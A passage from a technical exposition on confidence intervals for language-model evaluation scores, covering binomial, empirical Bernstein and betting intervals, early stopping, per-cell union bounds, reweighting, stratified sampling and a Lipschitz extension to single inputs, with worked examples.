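For 450 correct out of 500, the interval is 87.1% to 92.3%. It always has positive width and stays between 0 and 1, but it has no finite-sample guarantee. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, its coverage was mostly within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, but fell to 89% in the worst case, with 11 questions and an expected score of 0.95. The paper recommends the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds roughly two right and two wrong answers to the data and then applies the normal formula. The coverage of that interval never fell below 92.5%.

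The lack of a guarantee matters when failures are rare. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the one-sided Wilson limit is 0.27%, slightly below the exact limit of 0.30%. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.28% has a 6% chance of passing all 1,000 trials, and the Wilson limit would then be below the true rate. An evaluator certifying that something almost never fails should therefore use the exact limit. For error bars on an ordinary benchmark score, Wilson's interval is adequate and slightly narrower.

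A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution for $R$. With a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the distribution of $R$ after the test is a beta distribution with parameters $1 + S$ and $1 + n - S$. The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution. For 450 out of 500, it agrees with Wilson's interval to a tenth of a percentage point. If the prior is right, the evaluator can say that $R$ lies in this interval with 95% probability, which can't be said of a confidence interval.

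However, the simulation by Bowyer and colleagues favours the Bayesian interval, because it drew the true scores from the same uniform distribution that the interval takes as its prior. This guarantees 95% coverage on average. They also tried other distributions of true scores, and found that Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of normal intervals. With 500 questions the prior makes little difference, but with few failures it can matter a good deal. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a uniform prior gives an upper limit of 0.30% on the failure rate. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives 0.19%. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.20% passes 1,000 trials without a failure 13.5% of the time, so the Jeffreys limit would be too low that often.

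Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals work on benchmarks with thousands of independent questions. They don't name a minimum sample size, because it depends on the test, and they argue that the better methods need no extra computation. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) supports and extends their advice on single pass/fail scores. Arawjo simulated tests with fewer than 100 items, using both invented distributions and real benchmark results. Arawjo also recommends Wilson's interval for pass/fail scores and warns against bootstrap intervals, which were overconfident nearly everywhere. For partial credit, Arawjo recommends a t-interval computed on the log-odds scale and converted back. Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues mainly about comparisons between models, where the latter's Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 items.

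None of these intervals accounts for dependence between scores. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, repeated trials shared a prompt and a game. Resampling whole groups of trials instead of single trials made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals.

### Partial credit and the empirical Bernstein bound

The binomial distribution doesn't describe scores with partial credit, and their variance can be far smaller than that of pass/fail scores with the same average. If an evaluator knew the variance, Bennett's inequality from 1962 would give a margin of

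$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}$$

on one side. In practice the variance is unknown. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced it with the sample variance. They proved that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by more than $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(n-1)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. They then spent half the failure probability on this statement and half on Bennett's inequality. The resulting margin is

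$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

For a two-sided interval, $\ln(4/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$. The bound requires only that the scores be independent and between 0 and 1. Its first term shrinks with the standard deviation. The second does not depend on the standard deviation, and accounts for error in estimating the variance and for rare extreme scores.

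With 450 correct out of 500, the first term is 4.0 points and the second is 2.0, so the total is 6.0, barely below Hoeffding's 6.1. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the first term is zero and the one-sided limit is 0.86%, which is much lower than Hoeffding's 3.9% but nearly three times the exact limit. The bound is more useful for graded scores that lie close together. If essay marks on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.1, the half-width is 3.4 points with 500 essays. With 2,000 essays it is 1.2 points, compared with Hoeffding's 3.0.

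| Method | 450 correct of 500, two-sided 95% | No failures in 1,000, one-sided 95% limit | Guaranteed coverage at every $n$ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, simple formula | 83.9% to 96.1% | 3.9% | Yes | Any from 0 to 1 |
| Hoeffding, sharper form | 86.0% to 93.3% | 0.30% | Yes | Any from 0 to 1 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 84.0% to 96.0% | 0.86% | Yes | Any from 0 to 1 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 87.0% to 92.5% | 0.30% | Yes | Pass/fail |
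| Wilson | 87.1% to 92.3% | 0.27% | No | Pass/fail |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 87.1% to 92.3% | 0.30% | No | Pass/fail |
| Normal | 87.4% to 92.6% | 0% | No | Any |

The fixed charge can make the empirical Bernstein bound looser than Hoeffding's. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, worked out exactly when. Writing $L$ for $\ln(2/\delta)$, the empirical Bernstein limit is the looser one whenever

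$$\hat\sigma^2 > \frac{1}{4}\left(1 - \frac{7\sqrt{2nL}}{3(n-1)}\right)^2.$$

If the expression in brackets is negative, as it is for very small samples, the empirical Bernstein limit is looser for any variance. With 500 questions and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.128, so Hoeffding's limit is tighter for pass/fail accuracies between about 15% and 85%.

This comparison is generous to the empirical Bernstein bound. Kotte uses $\ln(2/\delta)$ in both formulas, although a one-sided Hoeffding limit needs only $\ln(1/\delta)$. For two-sided 95% intervals with the correct constant in each, the accuracy at which empirical Bernstein becomes narrower is higher:

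| Questions | Empirical Bernstein is narrower above an accuracy of |
|---|---|
| 100 | 98.8% |
| 500 | 89.7% |
| 1,000 | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | 76.5% |
| No limit | 69.9% |

By symmetry, it is also narrower for accuracies equally close to zero. The last row follows from a result of Shekhar and Ramdas, which implies that at 95% confidence, even with unlimited data, the empirical Bernstein interval is narrower only if the standard deviation is below 0.458.

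Kotte also tested the methods on real outputs. Six language models answered questions or extracted information, and each system gave an answer only when a confidence score was high enough. The methods then tried to certify, with 90% confidence, that the error rate among the answers given was below a target. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets of up to 20%, Hoeffding's bound certified 51, empirical Bernstein 72 and a betting method 80. At a target of 40%, Hoeffding's bound certified the most, with 57 of 179 combinations, compared with 55 for the betting method and 48 for empirical Bernstein. Systems that qualify only at a loose target make many errors, so their variance is high and the fixed term added to exploit low variance brings little benefit. Kotte notes that the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which combines Hoeffding's sharper form with a 2004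 inequality by Vidmantas Bentkus, is never looser than the simple Hoeffding limit.

Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, suggest another method for partial credit. It sorts the observed scores and repeatedly simulates what fraction of the population might lie at or below each one. For an upper limit, it assumes that the rest of the population scores as high as these fractions allow, and takes the 95th percentile of the resulting averages. On pass/fail scores this gives the exact binomial limit. They proved that the method's coverage is correct for pass/fail scores and for scores that take only two values, one of which is the maximum. For other bounded scores, they conjecture that it is correct and support this with simulations, so the method is unsuitable for an evaluator who needs a proven guarantee.

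### Betting against a candidate average

Betting intervals adapt to the variance and come with a proof for every bounded score. To test whether the expected score could be some value $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against $m$ before seeing each score. After score $s_i$, the gambler's wealth is

$$W_i = W_{i-1}\bigl(1 + \ell_i (s_i - m)\bigr).$$

The stake $\ell_i$ may depend on earlier scores but not on the next one, and it must be small enough that wealth never becomes negative. A positive stake is a bet that the true average is above $m$. If the expected score is $m$, the game is fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at one unit under any strategy. By Markov's inequality, the chance of finishing with 20 units or more is then at most 5%. The 95% interval consists of every $m$ for which the gambler does not reach 20 units.

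To test $m = 0.85$, the gambler can use a constant stake of 0.392. Each right answer then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.059, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.667. These multipliers average exactly 1 if the model is right 85% of the time. After 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones, one unit has grown to 232, so the evaluator rules out 0.85. Against $m = 0.88$, the same answers turn one unit into only 2.7, even with the stake best suited to a 90% model, so 0.88 stays in the interval. For a two-sided interval, the evaluator divides the starting money between a gambler who bets that the average is higher than $m$ and one who bets that it is lower.

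The gambler doesn't know in advance that the model will score 90%, so practical methods set each stake using the scores so far. A poor choice of stakes makes the interval wider but never invalid. The interval also depends on the order of the questions, so the evaluator must fix that order before seeing the scores.

Hoeffding's interval is a betting interval with a constant stake and a slightly unfair game. Voráček and Orabona show that it can be wider than necessary because the gambler keeps betting after passing the threshold and may finish with less money than the threshold requires. Their strategy recalculates the stake from the number of questions left and the growth still needed, and stops betting once the gambler's money reaches the threshold. When they apply this rule to Hoeffding's bets, the interval is never wider than the original and sometimes narrower.

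The betting interval can't be made much narrower. Shekhar and Ramdas derived a minimum width for any interval with guaranteed coverage, and the betting interval is within roughly a factor of two of it, apart from a logarithmic term. In large samples, the betting interval is also at least as narrow as the interval Bernstein's inequality gives when the true variance is known. For scores with partial credit, betting is usually the best choice if the evaluator can run the code, but the empirical Bernstein bound has a formula that a reader can check by hand.

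### Stopping a test early

Evaluators often want to stop a test as soon as the answer looks clear, particularly when each run is expensive. All the intervals above except the betting ones assume a sample size fixed in advance, so they are no longer valid if evaluators check the data repeatedly to decide when to stop.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a filter's failure rate is below 1%. Under the exact limit, 299 trials with no failures are enough, and so are 473 trials with one failure. A developer who checks at 299, and continues to 473 if there has been one failure, has two chances to reach that conclusion. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the developer succeeds at the first check 5.0% of the time and at the second another 2.6%, so the error rate is 7.6% instead of 5%, and further checks would raise it more.

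If the developer plans a few looks in advance, a union bound restores the guarantee. With ten planned looks, each at a failure probability of 0.005, Hoeffding's half-width at any given $n$ increases by 27%.

With betting intervals, the evaluator can check the interval after every question and stop for any reason. This follows from Ville's inequality (1939), which strengthens Markov's. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with one unit has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20 units. Suppose the gambler stops betting on reaching 20 units. The game is still fair, so expected wealth remains one unit. If the gambler reached 20 units more than 5% of the time, expected wealth would be above one unit. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call the series of intervals a confidence sequence. Once the evaluator has excluded a value, it can stay excluded, so the interval never has to widen.

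The gambler's wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested, no matter when the evaluator stops. For the filter, a gambler who bets everything on there being no failures reaches 20 units after 299 clean trials, the same number as in the exact test, but loses everything if one trial fails. A more cautious gambler could choose stakes suited to a true failure rate of 0.2%, and would then reach 20 units after 373 trials with no failures, or 574 with one. The chance of wrongly certifying a filter that fails 1% of the time stays below 5% however often the developer checks the results.

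This protection requires that the questions arrive in random order. If the easy ones come first, the gambler wins a lot on the early scores, and the evaluator may stop with a bound that is too optimistic. The protection also covers only the decision to stop. An evaluator who revises the filter still needs a fresh sample, and the gambler starts again with one unit.

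## Bounding every cell at once and combining the cells

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 2,000 inputs, divided into 20 cells of 100. Hoeffding's 95% interval for the model's overall average has a half-width of 3.0 points. If the evaluator also publishes an interval for each cell and wants 95% confidence that all 20 contain the true cell averages, each needs a half-width of 18.3 points. Most of the difference comes from the smaller samples, since a 95% interval for one cell considered alone has a half-width of 13.6 points.

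### A guarantee for every cell

The evaluator draws all $n$ inputs from $D$ and then sorts them into cells, so the counts $n_k$ vary by chance. Hoeffding's inequality still works inside each cell. Given the counts, the $n_k$ inputs in cell $k$ are independent draws from the part of $D$ that lies in that cell, and their average score $\hat R_k$ has expected value $R_k$. The evaluator allows each cell a failure probability of $\delta/K$ instead of $\delta$, which gives a half-width of

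$$\epsilon_k = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n_k}}.$$

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the $K$ intervals is false is at most $K \times \delta/K = \delta$. This bound holds for every possible set of counts, so it also holds before the draw. The argument fails if the evaluator used the scores to choose the cell boundaries.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* proves its bound for experimental conditions in the same way but uses the smallest $n_k$ for every condition, so the bound is valid but wider than necessary for conditions with more data.

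The half-width grows slowly with the number of cells if the number of inputs per cell stays the same. With 100 inputs in each cell, it is 18.3 points for 20 cells, 20.4 for 100 cells and 23.0 for 1,000. The union bound is only slightly looser than necessary here. Scores in different cells are independent given the counts, so with 20 cells the evaluator could replace $\delta/K = 0.0025$ with $1 - 0.95^{1/20} = 0.00256$, which would narrow each half-width by about 0.03 points.

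Real benchmarks often have too few questions per cell for tight bounds. MMLU averages 246 questions in each of its 57 subjects. At that size, the simultaneous half-width for a subject is 12.5 points, compared with 1.1 for the whole exam. To save computation, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* tested its models on a sample of 300 MMLU questions spread over all 57 subjects. The half-width for that sample is 7.8 points for the overall average, but 88 points for a subject with five questions, which is nearly vacuous.

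The narrower intervals for a single average also work here, with $\delta/K$ in place of $\delta$. If a model gets 90 of the 100 questions in one cell right, the simple Hoeffding interval at $\delta/20$ runs from 71.7% to 100%, and the exact binomial interval runs from 77.8% to 96.9%.

Estimating differences between cells takes far more data than estimating the cell averages. With four cells, 1,015 inputs in each are enough to bound every cell average to within 5 points. To estimate the difference between two cells to within 5 points, the evaluator needs each average to within 2.5 points, which takes about four times as many inputs. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* uses a slightly more cautious formula for this case and gets 4,616 responses per condition, or about 18,500 in total.

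### Empty cells and unequal shares of δ

A cell with no test inputs gets the interval from 0 to 1. This interval can't be false, so it doesn't use up any failure probability, and the evaluator can set $K$ to the number of cells that contain at least one input. Random sampling misses small cells fairly often. For example, a cell of mass 0.1% has a 13.5% chance of being empty in a sample of 2,000. If empty cells have a total weight of 3% in the mix the evaluator wants to average over, the lower limit has to count them as 0 and the upper limit as 1, which adds 3 points to the interval's full width.

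The evaluator can divide the failure probability $\delta$ unequally among the cells, provided the shares add up to $\delta$ and are set without looking at the scores. Suppose one of the 20 cells contains medical emergencies and matters more than the others. Giving it half of $\delta$ and splitting the rest equally among the other 19 reduces its half-width from 18.3 to 14.8 points and raises theirs to only 19.1.

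*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* splits $\delta$ unequally among 20 claims about a pool of language models. A third of $\delta$ goes to one claim about the probability that at least one model in the pool answers a question correctly. Eight claims about single models share another third, and eleven claims about routers, which choose a model for each question, share the rest. By Hoeffding's formula, this makes the interval for the pool about 15% narrower than an equal split would, and the intervals for routers about 4% wider.

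However, a larger share of $\delta$ can't make up for a very small sample. A cell with ten inputs has a half-width of 57.8 points at $\delta/20$, and it would still have a half-width of 42.9 points if the evaluator gave it the entire $\delta$.

### From the cells back to the average

Because $R$ is a weighted average of the $R_k$, an evaluator can obtain an interval for $R$ by averaging the upper limits of the cells and averaging the lower limits. The interval is valid, but with 20 equal cells its half-width is still 18.3 points. Compared with applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to all 2,000 scores, it is wider by a factor of

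$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln(2K/\delta)}{\ln(2/\delta)}},$$

which is 6.0 in this example. The evaluator would need about 72,500 inputs to get back to 3.0 points by this route. The averaged limits allow for all twenty sample means being 18.3 points too high at the same time. In fact the errors in different cells are independent, so they partly cancel.

To take advantage of the cancellation, the evaluator applies Hoeffding's inequality once, to the weighted sum. Let $w_k$ be the weight of cell $k$ in the average of interest. The estimate is

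$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \hat R_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{i \text{ in cell } k} \frac{w_k}{n_k}\, s_i.$$

Each score in cell $k$ can move this sum by at most $w_k/n_k$. As with passages of unequal size, what matters is the sum of the squared ranges. Cell $k$ contributes $n_k (w_k/n_k)^2 = w_k^2/n_k$ to that sum, so the half-width is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k^2}{n_k}}.$$

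With weights of 1/20 and 100 inputs per cell, the sum is 1/2,000 and the half-width is 3.0 points again. $K$ no longer appears in the logarithm, because the evaluator makes only one claim.

*Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) gives the same bound and warns against a similar-looking shortcut, which is to apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 20 cell averages, treating them as 20 quantities between 0 and 1. The shortcut is valid but gives a half-width of 30.4 points, ten times too wide, because it ignores that each cell average already combines 100 scores.

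The same problem arises in tests that an evaluator can stop early. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) discusses a method by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark that avoids adding up the cell bounds. To rule out an overall average of 0.85, for example, the method checks every combination of cell averages that would produce 0.85. A separate gambler bets in each cell, and the method multiplies their winnings. It rules out 0.85 only if the product is large enough for every combination. Modest evidence from many cells can therefore combine into strong evidence about the overall average.

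The union bound is therefore worth using only when a claim depends on individual cells. Some single-number scores do depend on them. Chojecki (2025), in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*, scores an agent by a weighted sum over families of tasks, minus penalties for cost and for uneven results across families. In Chojecki's bound, the error in the weighted sum shrinks as the total number of runs grows, but the error in the unevenness penalty shrinks only as the number of runs per task grows, because that penalty depends on each family's average.

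Choosing the best model for each cell creates the same difficulty. Suppose a company sends every request to whichever of eight models does best on requests of that kind, and wants to know the highest accuracy this could achieve. The best model in each cell is uncertain, so a single bound on a fixed weighted sum is not enough. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* bounds every model in every cell and adds up the largest limit from each cell. With 20 cells and eight models, this takes 160 bounds, each with a failure probability of about 0.0003.

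Simultaneous cell bounds are also useful when the evaluator doesn't know the mix in advance. If every measured cell average is within 18.3 points of its true value, so is the average over any mix, even one that a reader picks after seeing the cell scores. The bound on a weighted sum gives 95% confidence only for weights fixed beforehand.

### Reweighting to a different mix

An evaluator who knows how often each kind of input occurs in actual use can set $w_k$ to those frequencies. The width then depends on how far the mix in use is from the mix in the test. A convenient summary is the effective sample size,

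$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2/n_k},$$

which is the number of inputs drawn directly from the new mix that would give the same half-width.

In the test with 100 inputs in each of 20 cells, suppose one cell makes up half of actual use and the other 19 share the rest equally. That cell contributes $0.5^2/100 = 0.0025$ to the sum, and the other 19 together contribute only 0.00013. The half-width increases from 3.0 to 7.0 points and the effective sample size is 380, because 1,900 of the 2,000 tests are in cells that now make up half of use instead of 95%.

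The evaluator could also use a common form of reweighting, which multiplies each score by the ratio of its cell's new mass to its old one and then averages all 2,000 results. Scores in the heavy cell are multiplied by ten, so Hoeffding's inequality must be applied with a range of 0 to 10 for every term. The half-width becomes 30.4 points, and the effective sample size is 20. Working from the actual counts avoids this loss. *On Nonasymptotic Confidence Intervals for Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) describes a similar gap in the analysis of experiments. If each of $n$ subjects has probability $\pi$ of receiving a treatment, earlier intervals based on Hoeffding's lemma had an effective sample size of order $n\pi^2$, and the paper's own intervals have one of order $n\pi$. For $n = 2{,}000$ and $\pi = 0.05$, these expressions equal 5 and 100.

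Reweighting can change a result substantially. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well language models detect money laundering in synthetic bank records. One of its test sets has just over a million transactions, of which 0.12% are illicit. The paper keeps all 1,251 illicit transactions and samples two harmless ones for each. A detector that flags everything would have a precision (the share of flagged transactions that are illicit) of 33.3% on this sample, but 0.12% on the full test set. After weighting, the seven language models tested had a precision close to that of flagging everything, although most found nearly all the illicit transactions when given no examples in the prompt.

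### How many inputs to test in each cell

If an evaluator can choose the counts in advance, the best choice depends on whether the claim is about the weighted average or the cell averages. Hoeffding's half-width for the weighted average is smallest when $n_k$ is proportional to $w_k$, and the effective sample size is then the full $n$. For cell averages, equal counts minimize the width of the widest of the $K$ intervals.

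The table uses a population in which one cell has half the mass and 19 small cells share the rest. The evaluator has 2,000 inputs to allocate. The half-widths for cells are simultaneous, and all figures are in points.

| Allocation | Large cell | Each small cell | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (100 in every cell) | 18.3 | 18.3 | 7.0 |
| Proportional (1,000 and about 53) | 5.8 | 25.2 | 3.0 |
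| Halfway between (550 and about 76) | 7.8 | 20.9 | 3.4 |

The compromise in the last row is attractive if the evaluator wants both kinds of claim. It widens the interval for the overall average by 0.4 points and narrows the interval for each small cell by more than 4 points on either side.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) considers the same choice when people check a sample of a language model's answers, grouped by the model's reported confidence. Models often report similar confidence for nearly every answer, so most answers fall into one or two groups. Equal allocation then uses many of the checks on groups that contain few answers. Proportional allocation gives the paper's strongest bound among the designs that don't require knowing the variances.

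### When the mix is an estimate

An evaluator can bound $R$ itself from a random sample without knowing the cell masses, because weighting each cell by its share of the sample, $n_k/n$, gives the ordinary sample mean. The masses matter when the evaluator wants to reweight the cells to match a mix known only from another sample, such as a log of real requests.

Suppose the evaluator sorts $m$ logged requests into the cells and uses their shares $\hat q_k$ as estimates of the true masses $q_k$. The Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality limits the total error in the shares. In the form that Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, use, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

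$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\hat q_k - q_k| \le \sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over all $2^K$ groups of cells. The total error is twice the largest amount by which any group's mass in the log exceeds its true mass. The evaluator applies the one-sided inequality to each group with failure probability $\delta/2^K$, and the logarithm of $2^K$ gives the term $K \ln 2$.

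Errors in the shares can move the average score by at most half of this total, because overestimates in some cells must be balanced by underestimates in others. In the example where one cell makes up half of use, if the evaluator splits $\delta$ equally between the scores and the shares, the scores contribute 7.6 points to the half-width. The shares add 6.6 points with 2,000 logged requests, for a half-width of 14.2, and 0.9 points with 100,000 requests, for a half-width of 8.5.

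For a single model chosen independently of the log, we can use a narrower bound that doesn't depend on $K$. We replace each logged request with $R_k$, the model's expected score in that request's cell. The values $R_k$ are unknown but fixed and lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average over the log, with $n = m$. With 2,000 requests, errors in the shares contribute 3.3 points instead of 6.6, and the total is 10.9.

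The Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality has the advantage of covering all possible cell scores at once. This matters when the scores depend on the same data as the shares, as they do if the developer trained the model on those data. For a fixed list of models, a union bound over the list is usually narrower. With 20 cells and 2,000 requests, it stays narrower until the list has about half a million models.

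The bound grows with $\sqrt{K}$, and no bound that holds for every distribution can avoid this. Kawaguchi and colleagues report that a 2017 paper claimed to improve on $\sqrt{K}$, but other researchers refuted the claim in 2020, and the paper's authors accepted the refutation. Kawaguchi and colleagues instead give bounds that depend on the distribution. One of them weights each cell by the square root of its mass, so cells with almost no mass add little.

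### Stratified sampling and intervals that use the variance

In stratified sampling, the evaluator fixes the number of inputs to draw from each cell. With 2,000 inputs, Hoeffding's half-width for the overall average is 3.0 points whether the evaluator samples at random from the whole population or in fixed proportions from the cells. Stratified sampling can make the estimate much more accurate, but only an interval that uses the variance can reflect that gain.

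Write $\sigma_k^2$ for the variance of a score inside cell $k$. If the weights match the cell masses, the variance of a randomly drawn score is

$$\sum_k w_k\sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k (R_k - R)^2.$$

It combines variation within cells and variation between them. Proportional stratified sampling removes the variation between cells, because every sample contains each cell in proportion to its share of the inputs.

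Stratification helps more when the cells' expected scores differ more. Suppose half of the inputs are easy, with an expected score of 0.98, and half are hard, with an expected score of 0.10. The variance of a random score is 0.248, of which only 0.055 lies within the cells. With 2,000 inputs and known variances, Bernstein's inequality gives a half-width of 3.1 points for a random sample and 1.5 for a stratified one. If the expected scores were 0.75 and 0.65 instead, stratification would lower the variance by only about 1% and barely change the half-width.

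The evaluator can reduce the variance further by testing more inputs in cells where scores vary more. Neyman's 1934 rule allocates inputs to each cell in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains the rule by noting that an extra input in cell $k$ lowers the variance of the estimate by $w_k^2\sigma_k^2/[n_k(n_k+1)]$, so the next input should go to the cell where this reduction is largest. In the example with easy and hard inputs, the rule sends 68% of the tests to the hard half, which reduces the variance by a further 12%.

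However, the variances are unknown before grading, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) substitutes a measure of how much a surrogate model's answers to each question differ in meaning, and also groups the questions by this measure. Its mean squared error was on average 83.7% of uniform sampling's, which would make an interval about 9% narrower.

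*TS-Neyman* estimates the variances and adjusts the allocation as scores come in. The counts then depend on the scores, so the argument that treats each cell as $n_k$ independent draws no longer applies. An evaluator who allocates tests this way and wants a guarantee should use betting intervals.

In practice the savings are often modest. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) studies evaluations in which a language model grades many outputs and people review some of them. Reviewing a larger share of some groups than of others saved up to 12.9% of the human reviews. The saving was largest when the model's grades explained 80% of the variance in human grades in one group and 10% in the other, and it was smaller when the groups were more alike.

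The money-laundering study shows that an estimate can become accurate while its confidence interval stays wide. Nitarach and colleagues sorted harmless transactions by how suspicious they looked to simpler detectors, and kept all the most suspicious ones. They then measured F1, a score that combines precision with the share of illicit transactions found, for a detector they hadn't used in the sorting. The typical error was between 0 and 2.6 points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 for uniform sampling of the harmless transactions. But their conservative 95% intervals were 27 to 55 points wide.

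The interval is wide partly because of the weights. In the larger sample, 2,139 harmless transactions represent about a million others, so a single false alarm among them counts as about 474 in the estimate. The whole test contains 1,251 illicit transactions. A valid interval has to allow for false alarms that the sample missed, even if there were hardly any.

### An example with ten episodes per task

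Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten tasks, such as playing a toy piano and loading a dishwasher. Each task had ten scored episodes, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100.

The tasks are natural cells, each with a weight of one tenth. Hoeffding's half-width for the overall success rate is 13.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from 47% to 75%. For intervals that hold for all ten tasks at once, the half-width is 55 points, and the interval for a task with five successes in ten runs from 0% to 100%. To reduce the half-width to 10 points for all ten tasks at once, Artificial Analysis would have to run 300 episodes of each, or 3,000 in total. For the overall rate alone, 19 episodes of each task would be enough.

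Even so, the results support a few claims about single tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten episodes on the piano, the abacus and a conveyor-belt task, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. With exact binomial intervals at $\delta/10$, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is at least 55% on each of the first three tasks and at most 45% on laundry, so we can be confident that it is better at the piano than at laundry. The simple Hoeffding intervals cannot show this, because they overlap between 45% and 55%.

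Someone who wanted a robot mainly for housework would weight the tasks differently. If laundry and the dishwasher each count for 40% and the other eight tasks share the remaining 20%, the effective sample size is 31 and the half-width is 24.5 points.

An interval based on the variance would be narrower for the original equal weights. The tasks whose ten episodes all succeeded or all failed show no variation, so at most six tasks contribute to the estimated variance. The normal half-width is then at most 8.0 points, compared with 9.6 for an interval that ignores the tasks. But ten episodes are too few to show that a task's outcomes never vary, so this interval may well miss the true rate more than 5% of the time.

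These intervals depend on what counts as an independent draw. Before the scored episodes, each model practised a task five times and wrote notes, and every scored episode of that task started from a copy of those notes. The intervals therefore describe GPT-6.2 Astra with the notes it happened to write. Another round of practice might have produced better or worse notes and changed all ten results together. To cover that variation, an evaluator would have to treat each task's average as a single draw, which would increase the overall half-width from 13.6 to 42.9 points. Repeating the practice several times for each task would be a better use of extra computation than adding episodes that share one set of notes.

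## Extending a cell's bound to untested inputs with a Lipschitz condition

All the bounds so far concern averages. Someone with a single request wants to know how likely the model is to handle it well, and the average for the request's cell may be a poor guide. If a cell's expected score is 0.90, the model might have a 90% chance of success on every input in the cell, or it might always succeed on nine-tenths of them and always fail on the rest. To bound the score at one input, the evaluator has to assume a limit on how quickly the expected score changes between similar inputs.

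### The correction and when it applies

Let $m(x)$ be the expected score at input $x$, averaged over any randomness in the model's answers. The evaluator chooses a measure of distance between inputs and assumes that, for some number $L$,

$$|m(x) - m(x')| \le L \cdot \mathrm{dist}(x, x')$$

for every pair of inputs. A function with this property is $L$-Lipschitz, and the smallest $L$ that works is its Lipschitz constant. With $L = 2$, for example, the expected scores at two inputs 0.05 apart differ by at most 10 points. The units of distance don't matter, because doubling every distance halves $L$.

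The diameter $\Delta_k$ of cell $k$ is the largest distance between two inputs in it. The cell's expected score $R_k$ is an average of values of $m$ inside the cell, and each of those values is within $L\Delta_k$ of $m(x)$, so their average is too. Adding the cell's simultaneous half-width $\epsilon_k$ gives

$$|m(x) - \hat R_k| \le \epsilon_k + L\Delta_k$$

for every input in every cell at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The evaluator doesn't pay for the number of inputs, because everything after the $K$ cell bounds is simple arithmetic. In the test with 20 cells of 100 inputs, the simultaneous half-width is 18.3 points. If $L\Delta_k$ is 0.05, the half-width for any single input is 23.3 points.

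The evaluator can often tighten the bound by replacing $L\Delta_k$ with $L$ times the average distance from $x$ to the tested inputs in its cell. This is valid because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the scores to have the same expected value. If the cell is an interval and the tested inputs are spread evenly over it, this reduces the 5 points to 2.5 for an input at the end of the interval and 1.25 for one in the middle.

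The correction is also needed when the distribution of inputs within a cell changes, because reweighting alone works only if that distribution stays the same. The cell's new average is still an average of values of $m$ from the same cell, so it is within $L\Delta_k$ of the old one. In the same test, the correction raises the half-width for the overall average from 3.0 to 8.0 points, compared with 23.3 for a single input.

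The correction is also necessary when the evaluator tests one input to represent a whole cell, as engineers do when they test a controller at grid points. Repeated runs at that input estimate $m$ there, and only the Lipschitz condition relates this estimate to $m$ in the rest of the cell. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, the centre of a cube-shaped cell is at most half a diameter from every other point in the cell, so the correction is $L\Delta_k/2$.

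Neither the average over $D$ nor the cell averages $R_k$ need the correction, however abruptly $m$ changes. A random sample represents the regions where $m$ changes abruptly in proportion to how often inputs from them occur, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the averages directly.

### The cost in one, two and ten dimensions

Smaller cells reduce the correction but leave fewer inputs in each. Suppose that $L = 1$, each input is a point in the $d$-dimensional unit cube, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one coordinate (the sup-norm distance). The evaluator wants to know $m(x)$ to within 0.1 everywhere, with 95% confidence, and allows 0.05 for the cell diameter and 0.05 for sampling error.

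Cells with a diameter of 0.05 are cubes with sides of 0.05, so there are 20 along each axis and $20^d$ in total. Each cell then needs

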